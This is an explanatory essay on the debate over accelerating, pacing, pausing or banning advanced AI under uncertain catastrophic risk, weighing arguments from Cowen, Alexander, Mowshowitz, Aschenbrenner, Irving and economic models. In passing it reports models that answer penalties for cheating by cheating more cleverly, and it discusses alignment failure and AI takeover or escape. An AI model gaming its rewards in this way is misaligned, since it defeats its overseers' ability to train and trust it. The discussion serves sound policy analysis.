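# Whether to Accelerate Advanced AI Despite Uncertain Catastrophic Risks

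## What it means to accelerate, pace, pause or ban advanced AI

The debate over accelerating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about how quickly society should build more capable AI systems when nobody knows how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of speed expect new medicines, faster science and higher incomes, and think society would lose a great deal by waiting for them. Opponents fear accidents, misuse and, at worst, human extinction. Most people on both sides admit that they are guessing about the risk of extinction.

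A government can accelerate AI by subsidising chip factories or speeding up permits for data centres. Rejecting rules that would delay AI companies is also a form of acceleration, because it brings the technology sooner. Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, improvement in the most capable systems, for instance by requiring outside tests before each larger training run. A pause stops some or all development for a time, with stated conditions for resuming. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A ban prohibits building AI above some level of capability, with no fixed end. Bans and pauses can be hard to tell apart. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly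 agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it, which a reader could fairly call a very long pause.

Whether to accelerate advanced AI involves three questions: how fast to develop it, who decides, and what would change the answer. A six-month delay is a very different policy from a fifty-year delay, yet many people who argue about slowing down never say which they mean. People can also want different speeds for different kinds of AI, such as subsidies for AI that designs drugs and a ban on AI that is smarter than its makers.

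Who should set the pace of AI development is a separate question from how fast it should be, because someone may favour a slow pace and still distrust any body strong enough to enforce it. In the United States, the companies largely set their own pace. Six of them signed a White House accord in September 2026, but *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that it is voluntary.

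When people take a position on how fast to develop AI, they most often leave out what would change their minds. Someone who wants to accelerate until a specific warning sign appears holds a different view from someone who wants to accelerate regardless, though both will say "accelerate". Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has named one such sign in advance. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the sign is that its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. This is a mild condition because it calls for safeguards rather than a halt.

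### AGI, superintelligence and the other terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) defines it as a system that can quickly learn nearly all human intellectual tasks and do them at least as well as an intelligent person. He defines superintelligence as a system that can learn to do them far better, excluding tasks people already do almost perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses.

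The word "superintelligence" has recently become confusing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter point out that, for now, the new phrase has the same legal meaning as the old one, and that only Congress can change the definition in statute. Under the order's usage, a spam filter may count as super intelligence. Researchers and philosophers still use the word to mean a machine far beyond the best humans in nearly every field.

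Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. This makes alignment hard, because a system can score well in training for reasons its developers did not intend. Many arguments for slowing down rest on this difficulty, but solving it would not settle whether to slow down. Nielsen argues that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still do enormous damage if it served a doomsday cult. He worries about how much power such a system gives to its user or to itself.

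An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A war that killed a billion people would be horrifying, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it more loosely as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, and in that sense it has clearly begun. As Rodriguez explains the worry, a company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build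 its successor.

Outsiders can't easily judge how far along the loop is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks going through Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess, as Rodriguez reports it, was that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of its own AI explained roughly 80% of the gain. That would put the company at or near its own line. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs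 appears to account for much of the acceleration.

### Risk, uncertainty and the price of waiting

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A champagne maker faces risk when he cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows from experience roughly what share will, so he treats the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so unlike earlier ones that there are no similar cases to count. Later writers often use "radical uncertainty" for situations where no well-founded probabilities exist.

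The difference matters because the usual way of making a dangerous choice needs a number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that going ahead with advanced AI is worth 1 unit if all goes well and that a catastrophe would cost 100. Going ahead then has a positive expected value only if the probability *p* of catastrophe satisfies

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 > 0,

which means *p* below about 1%. Someone who knows that *p* is a tenth of a percent should go ahead, and someone who knows that it is 10% should not. Someone who thinks both figures defensible gets no answer from the sum. Many statisticians in the Bayesian tradition reject this way out. Anyone who has to act, they say, is in effect betting at some odds, and a rough number that people can criticise is better than a hidden one.

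Superintelligence is an awkward case even within Knight's second category. Nielsen gives three reasons why a detailed case for extinction is hard to make in advance. Any route to disaster that a person can describe today can be discovered without superhuman intelligence. An argument strong enough to convince everyone would probably change what people do and so prevent the predicted disaster. And the most direct proof would be a workable plan for killing everybody, which sensible people won't develop or publish. He grants that asking for details is still reasonable, since the physicists Szilard and Einstein could say which materials would split and why when they warned Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. His three reasons explain why a detailed argument is missing, but they can't substitute for one.

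Two further terms distinguish the danger of waiting from the danger of going ahead. Background risk is the danger that accumulates each year without advanced AI, from pandemics, nuclear war and other threats that a superintelligence might help prevent. Transition risk is the one-off danger of introducing the technology. If background risk is 0.1% a year and a successful transition would end it, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of danger. On survival alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces transition risk by more than roughly that much. If background risk is 1% a year, the same delay has to reduce transition risk by nearly ten points. Much of the disagreement among people who all want humanity to survive is about the size of these two risks, and there is no track record from which to estimate either.

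### The older dispute over precaution

The precautionary principle, a rule for dealing with unproven dangers, grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. Governments adopted a cautious version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against it. Few people object to that version. The Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists and activists in 1998, went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. Applied to AI, this strong version would require a developer to show that a new system is safe before building it, whereas under ordinary regulation someone else more often has to show that it is dangerous.

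In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including inaction, carries some danger. A regulator who holds back a drug until its safety is beyond doubt exposes patients to the disease in the meantime, and one who forbids nuclear power may get more coal smoke. Taken literally, the principle forbids approving the drug, delaying it and everything in between. Sunstein thought people believe it gives guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. His objection also applies to any simple case for halting AI, which must account for background risk too. But it supports acceleration less than accelerationists sometimes suppose, because in the same book Sunstein defended a narrower rule for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under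 that rule, precautions are justified so long as regulators also weigh their costs and the new dangers they create.

In 2004 Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to overcome human limits, proposed the proactionary principle as a direct rival to the precautionary principle. It starts from the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. Under this principle, regulators should judge dangers by the available science, not by public alarm, and count the benefits that a restriction would forgo. More allowed protective measures where harm is probable and severe. That test works tolerably for a pesticide, whose victims can be counted, but with AI the evidence may come too late. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, observes that dangers that do not exist yet are inherently hard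 to regulate, and that waiting until researchers understand them rigorously could mean waiting until the chance of catastrophe is already too high. If neither side can meet the burden of proof, assigning it to one of them decides the matter in advance.

### How capable AI is in late 2026

AI systems are improving very fast on standard tests. The research institute Epoch AI combines many of these tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Globaia chart based on the index shows the best model's score rising from 122 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 174 in November 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2), though older scores shift by a few points as Epoch refits the scale for new models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a second measure, the 50% time horizon, as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI is predicted to succeed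 half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces this horizon from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's margin of error for the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to establish an upper limit. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continues on tasks whose answers a computer can check, while METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful.

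The gap is wider in ordinary work. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version with formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave Fable 5.2 and five other models real tasks from Epoch's offices, none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Inside OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. Naam calculates that an 80% success rate is possible only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He concludes that the well-known charts are misleading. They do overstate what AI can do unsupervised, but a doubling in seven months does not suggest that progress has stalled.

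### Five positions

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can forecast where so large a change will lead, so society should go ahead and deal with the consequences as they come. Defenders of decentralised societies trust many competing firms, governments and citizens to try a new technology, notice what goes wrong and adapt. Others argue that delaying advanced AI causes more deaths than it prevents, because people keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime. Technological determinists expect someone to build advanced AI whatever anyone decides, so they think restraint mainly changes who builds it first. Supporters of pacing, pauses and bans hold that uncertainty about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction is itself a reason to slow down or stop.

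## The argument for going ahead when nobody can predict the outcome

Cowen (2023) set out his case in a short essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, four months after ChatGPT appeared. The essay is loosely written, but its argument comes down to seven steps:

1. Most living Americans have spent their lives in an unusual calm. The United States dominated much of the world, and no truly radical technology arrived.
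2. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of earlier radical technologies such as fire, the printing press and fossil fuels.
3. Nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. The right attitude is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely.
4. The calm is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so standing still is not an option.
5. AI could bring immense benefits, help with other threats to humanity and prolong American leadership.
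6. A civilisation that turns away from more intelligence lacks confidence in itself, and may not survive anyway.
7. So society should "take the plunge".

The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Fear of the danger is a poor reason to stop if nobody can say anything useful about it, and stopping won't preserve the calm if it is ending anyway. Cowen still favours work on alignment and has funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

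### The calm and the record of prediction

In his reply to Cowen's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that recent decades were so calm. He grew up with dial telephones and almost no computers, and most people he knows now spend their working day on phones and the internet. In March 2020 the pandemic changed daily life almost overnight. He also doubts that American power explains why Americans have been so safe. Cowen can accept all of this, because his argument depends only on the claim that people raised in quiet decades are bad at imagining upheaval. But optimists have the same weakness, so they are also bad at imagining a radical disaster.

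A better argument is that people have rarely been able to predict what a new technology would do. Cowen points out that the printing press made the scientific revolution possible but also helped bring about religious wars and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's day could have weighed these against each other, yet almost anyone redoing history would keep the press. Mowshowitz replies that people could have predicted the outline without the details. Someone who saw the first fires might have guessed that humans would use fire to master nature and dominate other animals. The Greeks told roughly this story in the myth of Prometheus, in which the gods kept fire from humans because they feared what humans would become.

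Hindsight makes that reply look stronger than it is. Many broad, sensible predictions have failed. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would always press against the food supply, shortly before industry allowed both to grow together. People have done better when they could reason from a physical mechanism. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the planet, though he could not have predicted social changes such as suburbs and package holidays. Cowen's "no one" is therefore too strong. Whether AI could escape human control depends partly on mechanisms, which researchers can study, and partly on how societies will respond, which forecasters have usually failed to predict.

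The historical record is also weak evidence about extinction, because only survivors can look back on it. If some earlier invention had carried a 20% chance of killing everyone, the people alive today would still see an unbroken record of survival. The record is good evidence about wars, lost jobs and harmful pamphlets, because those leave survivors.

### From not knowing to not worrying

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander says people made the same mistake about the arrival of AI, reasoning that because nobody knew when it would come, it must be a long way off. He could not tell which argument Cowen meant to make, so he considered three possibilities.

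Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions almost never kill everyone, so a vague worry should raise our estimate of the risk only slightly. Alexander asks what people should think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, with no record of such visits to consult. Someone could compare AI to a hundred major inventions since farming, none of which ended humanity, or to the dozen or so occasions on which a cleverer species of human arose and the older one died out. The fossil record is messier than that, since some early human species lived beside their successors for hundreds of thousands of years. But Alexander needs to show only that people have to argue for the comparison they choose, and Cowen doesn't argue for his.

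A second possibility is that Cowen meant something like this: the future could go in very many ways, extinction is only one of them, and so it must be unlikely. Cowen does write that existential risk is a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". A small example shows what is wrong with the inference. Suppose there are 100 possible scenarios, all equally likely, and 30 of them end in catastrophe. Each scenario has a 1% chance, so anyone who predicts a particular catastrophe will probably be wrong. The chance of some catastrophe is still

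30 × 1% = 30%.

A person can doubt every detailed story about how AI kills everyone and still think the total danger is large.

The example assumes that the scenarios are equally likely, an assumption a true agnostic has no grounds to make. The answer also depends on how finely one divides the scenarios. Splitting each of the 70 good scenarios into ten variants, and treating everything on the new list as equally likely, lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe to 30 in 730, or about 4%. Splitting each of the 30 bad ones instead raises it to 300 in 370, or about 81%. The estimate changes even though nothing in the world has, so counting scenarios can't show whether AI is safe or dangerous.

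Alexander's last guess is that Cowen treats any unproven danger as if it had no chance of happening. He compares this to early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, even though there was also no evidence that it didn't. He estimates a 33% chance of extinction from AI and asks Cowen for his own estimate.

Alexander is partly unfair to Cowen. He quotes Cowen's remark about distant possibilities and then the plunge, but leaves out the passage in between about the end of the calm and the benefits of AI. Cowen never reasons directly from ignorance to safety. Alexander also claims, questionably, that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a 50% chance. By that rule, "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" would have a combined chance of 150%, although at most one of them can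 be true.

Mowshowitz argues that not knowing the outcome is a reason to expect a bad one. In his view, most possible arrangements of the world contain nothing that people value, and Earth suits humans because human intelligence has been shaping it. If something smarter, faster and easy to copy takes over that role, a good outcome is the one that needs a special explanation. This argument is more interesting than the scenario count, but it has a similar weakness. Developers train AI on human writing and then adjust it towards behaviour they like, so they aren't picking at random from all possible minds. How far that narrows the possibilities is an empirical question, and nobody can settle it in either direction by appealing to ignorance.

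One can distrust all of these numbers without siding with Cowen. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, written after a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, mocks AI staff for trading odds of extinction that they have no framework to calculate. The writer still takes the warnings seriously, because developers are rapidly building systems that often do things nobody intended. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, told an audience in Toronto that the danger was credible enough to prepare for, whether its probability was 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry (2026) agrees in *Whatever the Odds* that the odds should affect how much society spends on understanding AI, but not whether it tries to understand it. Someone who rejects every estimate can accept this, but deciding whether to slow down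 is harder without a number, because slowing down means giving up far more than funding research does.

### Does anyone have a record worth trusting?

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI and founded an investment fund, argues that some people have shown they can forecast AI. He recalls that when Holden Karnofsky said in 2022 that AGI might come soon, Cowen answered that such forecasts made his head hurt. Within about a year, Cowen was calling AI a transformational advance. The people who had expected fast progress, including the main builders of GPT-3 who went on to found Anthropic, were worried about controlling AI. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years. He opposed a six-month pause, so his disagreement with Cowen was about the claim that nobody can know anything and about what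 to do while building AI.

His argument seriously weakens the claim that all forecasts are worthless, but it does less to show that the worried forecasters are right about catastrophe. Researchers predicted capability from steady trends that they could check every few months, but they have no past AI takeovers to learn from. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes this point by arguing that a patient should trust a doctor over an eight-year-old to read a scan, but perhaps not to predict the apocalypse. That comparison goes too far, since the people who train AI models know more than a child about how training goes wrong. They had also made smaller predictions that anyone can now check, such as that models trained to score well would learn to cheat. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe models that sometimes respond to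 penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. This is evidence about one ingredient of a takeover, but not about how likely a takeover is.

Cowen has made some predictions of his own. In a January 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that AI would add roughly half a percentage point a year to economic growth, because people and institutions would hold it back. That April he wrote that OpenAI's o3 model already counted as AGI. Friedman reports in *No One Knows What the Future of AI Holds* that in a 2026 conversation with the journalist Megan McArdle, Cowen again expected models to keep improving but to be held up by slow universities, imperfect rules and the frustration of getting the systems to work. That summer, in The Free Press, Cowen answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

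These are medium-term forecasts about a radical technology, which Cowen's 2023 essay says nobody is good at making. They may well be right. Slow institutions have often delayed new technology, and Cowen can say that he is extending an old pattern without predicting any particular future. But people who extrapolate trends in AI capability can make the same defence, and so can those who point out that nobody has yet learned to control systems smarter than themselves. Cowen also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which he can't know if the long-run effects are unknowable.

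### Formal models and the argument from market prices

Cowen has asked people who worry about AI risk for better evidence. In May 2023 he told Russ Roberts, host of the podcast EconTalk, that people could inspect models of climate change and Covid and test them against data, but that he could find no such model of extinction from AI after some twenty years of discussion. The complaint is reasonable, since this literature grew up mostly on blogs. An author who builds a formal model has to state every assumption, which helps critics find the weak ones.

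The demand for a model is odd coming from an agnostic, though. If nobody can foresee how AI will turn out, nobody can build a model that predicts it, and the lack of one isn't evidence about the danger. Economists have since modeled the choice, but they tend to take the level of risk as given. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones, calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. Readers can use such a model to see what follows from a 1% or a 10% risk, but not to find out which figure is right.

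Financial markets seem to offer a way around this problem, because investors lose money when they are wrong. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) explains the reasoning: if well-informed investors expected AI to transform the economy, asset prices should reflect it. Cowen challenges people who worry about AI on similar grounds, asking why they aren't betting on a crash if they believe what they say.

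The science writer Tom Chivers thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, with a small but real chance that it kills everyone. He argues that betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen replies that Chivers could keep his shares and also buy put options, which are contracts that pay out if prices fall below a set level. Options are cheap when that level is far below today's price, and Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them as insurance. He says most of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the options would pay out before everyone died. He suspects that few worriers buy them because, deep down, they don't expect things to be that bad.

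Many people who worry about AI say they have already bet on their views by buying shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, and that they got rich. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* records this as one of two standard answers. The other is that markets can't price an event nobody can foresee. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalls that the investment advice he got from people worried about AI safety was mostly to buy. Those purchases show that the worriers trusted their own forecasts of AI's power, but are weak evidence that AI is dangerous, since an investor who expected only good from AI would have bought Nvidia too.

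Put options are a better test of sincerity, though still a poor one. They pay off only if prices crash while exchanges still work, money still has value and the owner has time to spend it. Someone who fears a slow, visible breakdown should probably own some, but for someone who fears a sudden takeover, the payout would come too late to use. A worried person may also think that $10,000 does more good as a donation to safety research than as a payout in the last months of civilisation. Even if every worried person were insincere, that would not affect whether their arguments are sound.

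Interest rates give a more serious version of the market argument. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made it in 2023, first in an online essay and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. If savers believed in either future, they would lend less, and borrowers would have to pay them more. In a standard textbook model, the long-term interest rate after inflation is

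*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *θg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *h* the yearly chance of extinction, *g* the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Take *ρ* as 1% and *θ* as 1. With ordinary growth of 2% and no danger, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10%, it is 11%. If they expect growth of 2% and a 5% chance of extinction each year, it is 8%. In 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2.5%, close to the ordinary case.

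The result is a problem for anyone who expects drastic change soon. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, calculates that a believer in doom should still value American shares at about 20 times yearly earnings, as investors do now. An invented example shows how current share prices can fit that belief. In a simple valuation, the ratio of price to earnings is 1 ÷ (required return + yearly chance of doom − growth). A required return of 7%, no chance of doom and growth of 2% gives 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. Raising the yearly chance of doom to 5% and growth to 7% also gives 20. But this works only if investors still require 7%, and the interest-rate argument is that people with such beliefs would require much more. Shapira titled his segment on interest rates "Where Cowen Has Me".

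Low interest rates don't favour going ahead, however, because they are as much evidence against an early economic explosion as against early extinction. A supporter of acceleration can't use them to dismiss the danger while still expecting the boom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also left open the possibility that investors are wrong, in which case a person who knows better could profit by borrowing cheaply for the long term. Prices are also evidence about the distant effects of AI only if investors, as a group, can foresee them. Cowen can therefore use the market to question whether worriers are sincere, but he can't use it as a forecast while holding that forecasting is hopeless.

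### When standing still is not an option

Cowen expects to be asked whether anyone should board a plane with no idea whether it can land. He answers that the old calm is ending and everyone will face radical uncertainty anyway, so the remaining question is whether society gets anything in return. Mowshowitz says that if he had to board a plane eventually, he would work on aviation safety first.

Cowen's answer defeats any case for caution that ignores the risks we would face without AI. But those risks are no reason to think that AI would make the world safer. His argument depends on a prediction that advanced AI would reduce other dangers by more than the danger it adds.

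Aschenbrenner accepts that society is going ahead with AI, but thinks the choice between standing still and jumping is a false one. He recalls that people moved quickly from denying that Covid was a problem to calling it inevitable, when there were useful things to do in between. For AI, he proposed a crash programme of alignment research and independent tests of powerful models before companies release them. In 2026 Cowen has emphasised foreign rivals. The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page lists a March column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, with the warning that America's enemies won't slow AI down even if the government does.

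The remark about civilisations that turn away from intelligence is more rhetoric than argument. Mowshowitz answers that such a civilisation wants to survive, and that he would gladly make people smarter but objects to creating minds whose values nobody can predict. He largely accepts the better point behind the remark, that a society which habitually refuses new things becomes poorer and more brittle. He thinks America has refused new things this way in housing, clean energy and medicine. The habit is worth breaking, but a society can break it without accepting every new thing.

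### What can be undone, and what waiting could teach

Cowen has a good answer to critics who accuse him of treating ignorance as safety. Like Sunstein, he can say that inaction has its own dangers, and nobody can predict what would happen without advanced AI either. So uncertainty alone favours neither side, and the decision also depends on which mistakes people could correct later and what they would learn by waiting.

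In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a simpler choice of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A government can develop a wilderness now, which can't be undone, or leave it alone and decide later. Arrow and Fisher showed that a government which expects to learn more should be less ready to develop than today's best estimates suggest, even if it has no special dislike of risk, because leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. Development can still be justified if its benefits outweigh the harm of losing that choice.

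Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI is worth 100 if it goes well, that a catastrophe costs 1,000, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Building now has an expected value of

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

That is positive, so an ordinary calculation favours building now. But suppose that waiting ten years would reduce the benefit to 90 and reveal for certain whether AI was dangerous. Society would then build only if AI was safe, for an expected value of 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, nearly twice that of building now.

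If society learns nothing in those ten years and builds anyway, waiting is worth only 85.5 − 50 = 35.5, and it should have gone ahead at once. For cases in between, let *q* be the chance that research would expose the danger if there is one, and suppose it never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 35.5 + 50*q*, which is better than building now if *q* is above 19%. Cowen's answer can be included by adding a 1% chance that the ten years bring some other catastrophe, just as bad, which AI would have prevented. In that case, *q* has to be above about 40% for waiting to be better.

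So the decision depends heavily on whether waiting would produce knowledge. Supporters of going ahead can fairly say that researchers learn about advanced AI mostly by building it, and that a complete halt would cut off the best evidence. That is a reason to proceed in small steps, with the ability to stop between them, rather than all at once. Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down later when it matters more, which in Arrow and Fisher's terms means giving something up to keep an option open.

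Research done while waiting may also be much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models at Google DeepMind, expects such research to be able to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, but Henry quotes him as saying that "failure to do so tells us little". In the invented example, if research has a 50% chance of finding a real danger and finds nothing, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 5% to about 2.6%.

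Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects even less from waiting for answers. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and wants a pause now. He says the figure isn't precise, and offers it as a sign that the most basic disagreements about AI are unresolved. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course.

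A government that plans to go ahead until the danger is proven may therefore never see the proof in time. But if decisive evidence can't arrive before the danger does, *q* is close to zero, and there is little reason to wait just to learn more. A pause would then need another justification, such as giving researchers time to make AI safer, or the size of the risk itself. A 50% risk is easily large enough, since with the invented payoffs, going ahead stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe passes about 9%.

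Irving therefore doesn't need a probability anywhere near 50%, but he does need more than the claim that nobody knows. Experts disagree about whether the risk is above such a threshold. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Henry cites, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording, and critics thought the framing encouraged alarming answers. Cowen would say that these researchers are all guessing, and he is probably right. But a government that goes ahead is treating the risk as low enough to accept, even if it never estimates it.

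## The argument that decentralised societies can absorb technological bets

Near the end of his 2023 essay, Cowen gives a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on any forecast: "We designed/tolerated our decentralized society so we could take the plunge." He doesn't explain the line, but it belongs to a long tradition of arguing that a society with many independent decision-makers can try something risky without knowing how it will turn out, because most mistakes stay small and people learn from them. If that holds for AI, nobody has to settle how dangerous AI is before going ahead.

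### How a decentralised society learns

The learning process has four steps. Many people try different things. When a trial goes wrong, most of the damage falls on the people who ran it and their customers. Everyone else finds out when a price moves, a victim sues, an insurer raises its premiums or a competitor advertises its own product as safer. Then people drop what failed and copy what worked.

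A hospital alarm shows the process working, though not very well. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to American hospitals, built a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The model looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Outside researchers exposed the failure by checking its warnings against patients' records. By then hundreds of hospitals were using the model, so the error was much less local than the theory requires.

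Suppose 20 hospitals each need an AI tool, and every tool has a 10% chance of a hidden fault. If all 20 buy the same tool, there is a 10% chance that they all fail together. If each buys a different one and the faults are unrelated, an average of two hospitals will have a faulty tool, and the others can take their patients and warn everyone else. The average number of failures is two in both cases, but variety makes it much less likely that all the hospitals fail at once.

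### Hayek and Popper

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic account of why many decision-makers do better than one. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat came free this morning. No planner can collect facts like these, because they change constantly and are lost when averaged into statistics. Prices convey the part of this knowledge that other people need. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and tens of thousands of people use less tin, though hardly any of them know why.

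Hayek's argument is a good reason to let nurses, programmers and small manufacturers work out where a chatbot helps them. It is a weaker reason to leave the companies that build the models alone. Hayek granted that a well-chosen group of experts may be best placed to judge scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose the experts. Whether a new training method teaches a model to deceive its testers is a scientific question. Also, unless a court, a tax or an insurer adds the cost of harm to strangers, a chatbot's price doesn't rise when its maker risks everyone's safety.

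Cowen says that at some point a person's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" should pull them away from worrying about extinction. Karl Popper's work only partly supports this view. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he attacked planners who wanted to redesign a whole society at once. He recommended that reformers change one institution at a time, compare the result with what they expected, and correct it. They should also avoid changes so large that nobody can tell which cause had which effect. Releasing a model to a few thousand users and studying what happens fits this advice well, but taking a plunge does not, because it leaves no chance to compare results and adjust partway through.

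### Wildavsky and the harm done by forbidding error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, turned these ideas into a theory of risk. *Searching for Safety* (1988) starts from two ways of managing danger, which *Carrying the Fire* quotes as "trial and error, and trial without error." Trial without error is much the same as the strong precautionary principle. Wildavsky objects that people learn what is safe largely by trying things, so a rule against trials that might fail also blocks the discoveries that would have made life safer.

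One of his examples is jogging, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack during a run but lowers it for the rest of the week. An authority that counted only the deaths during runs would ban running, and more people would die. He applied the same reasoning to money. As the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* summarises it, wealthier people eat better, live in safer places and see doctors more often, so an expensive safety rule can cause more deaths than it prevents.

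Wildavsky distinguished "anticipation", which means predicting and preventing harm, from "resilience", which means recovering from harm and learning from it. He thought resilience was usually better, and recommended relying on anticipation only where people can predict the danger and know what to do about it. Advanced AI does not meet both conditions, so his theory at first seems to support Cowen.

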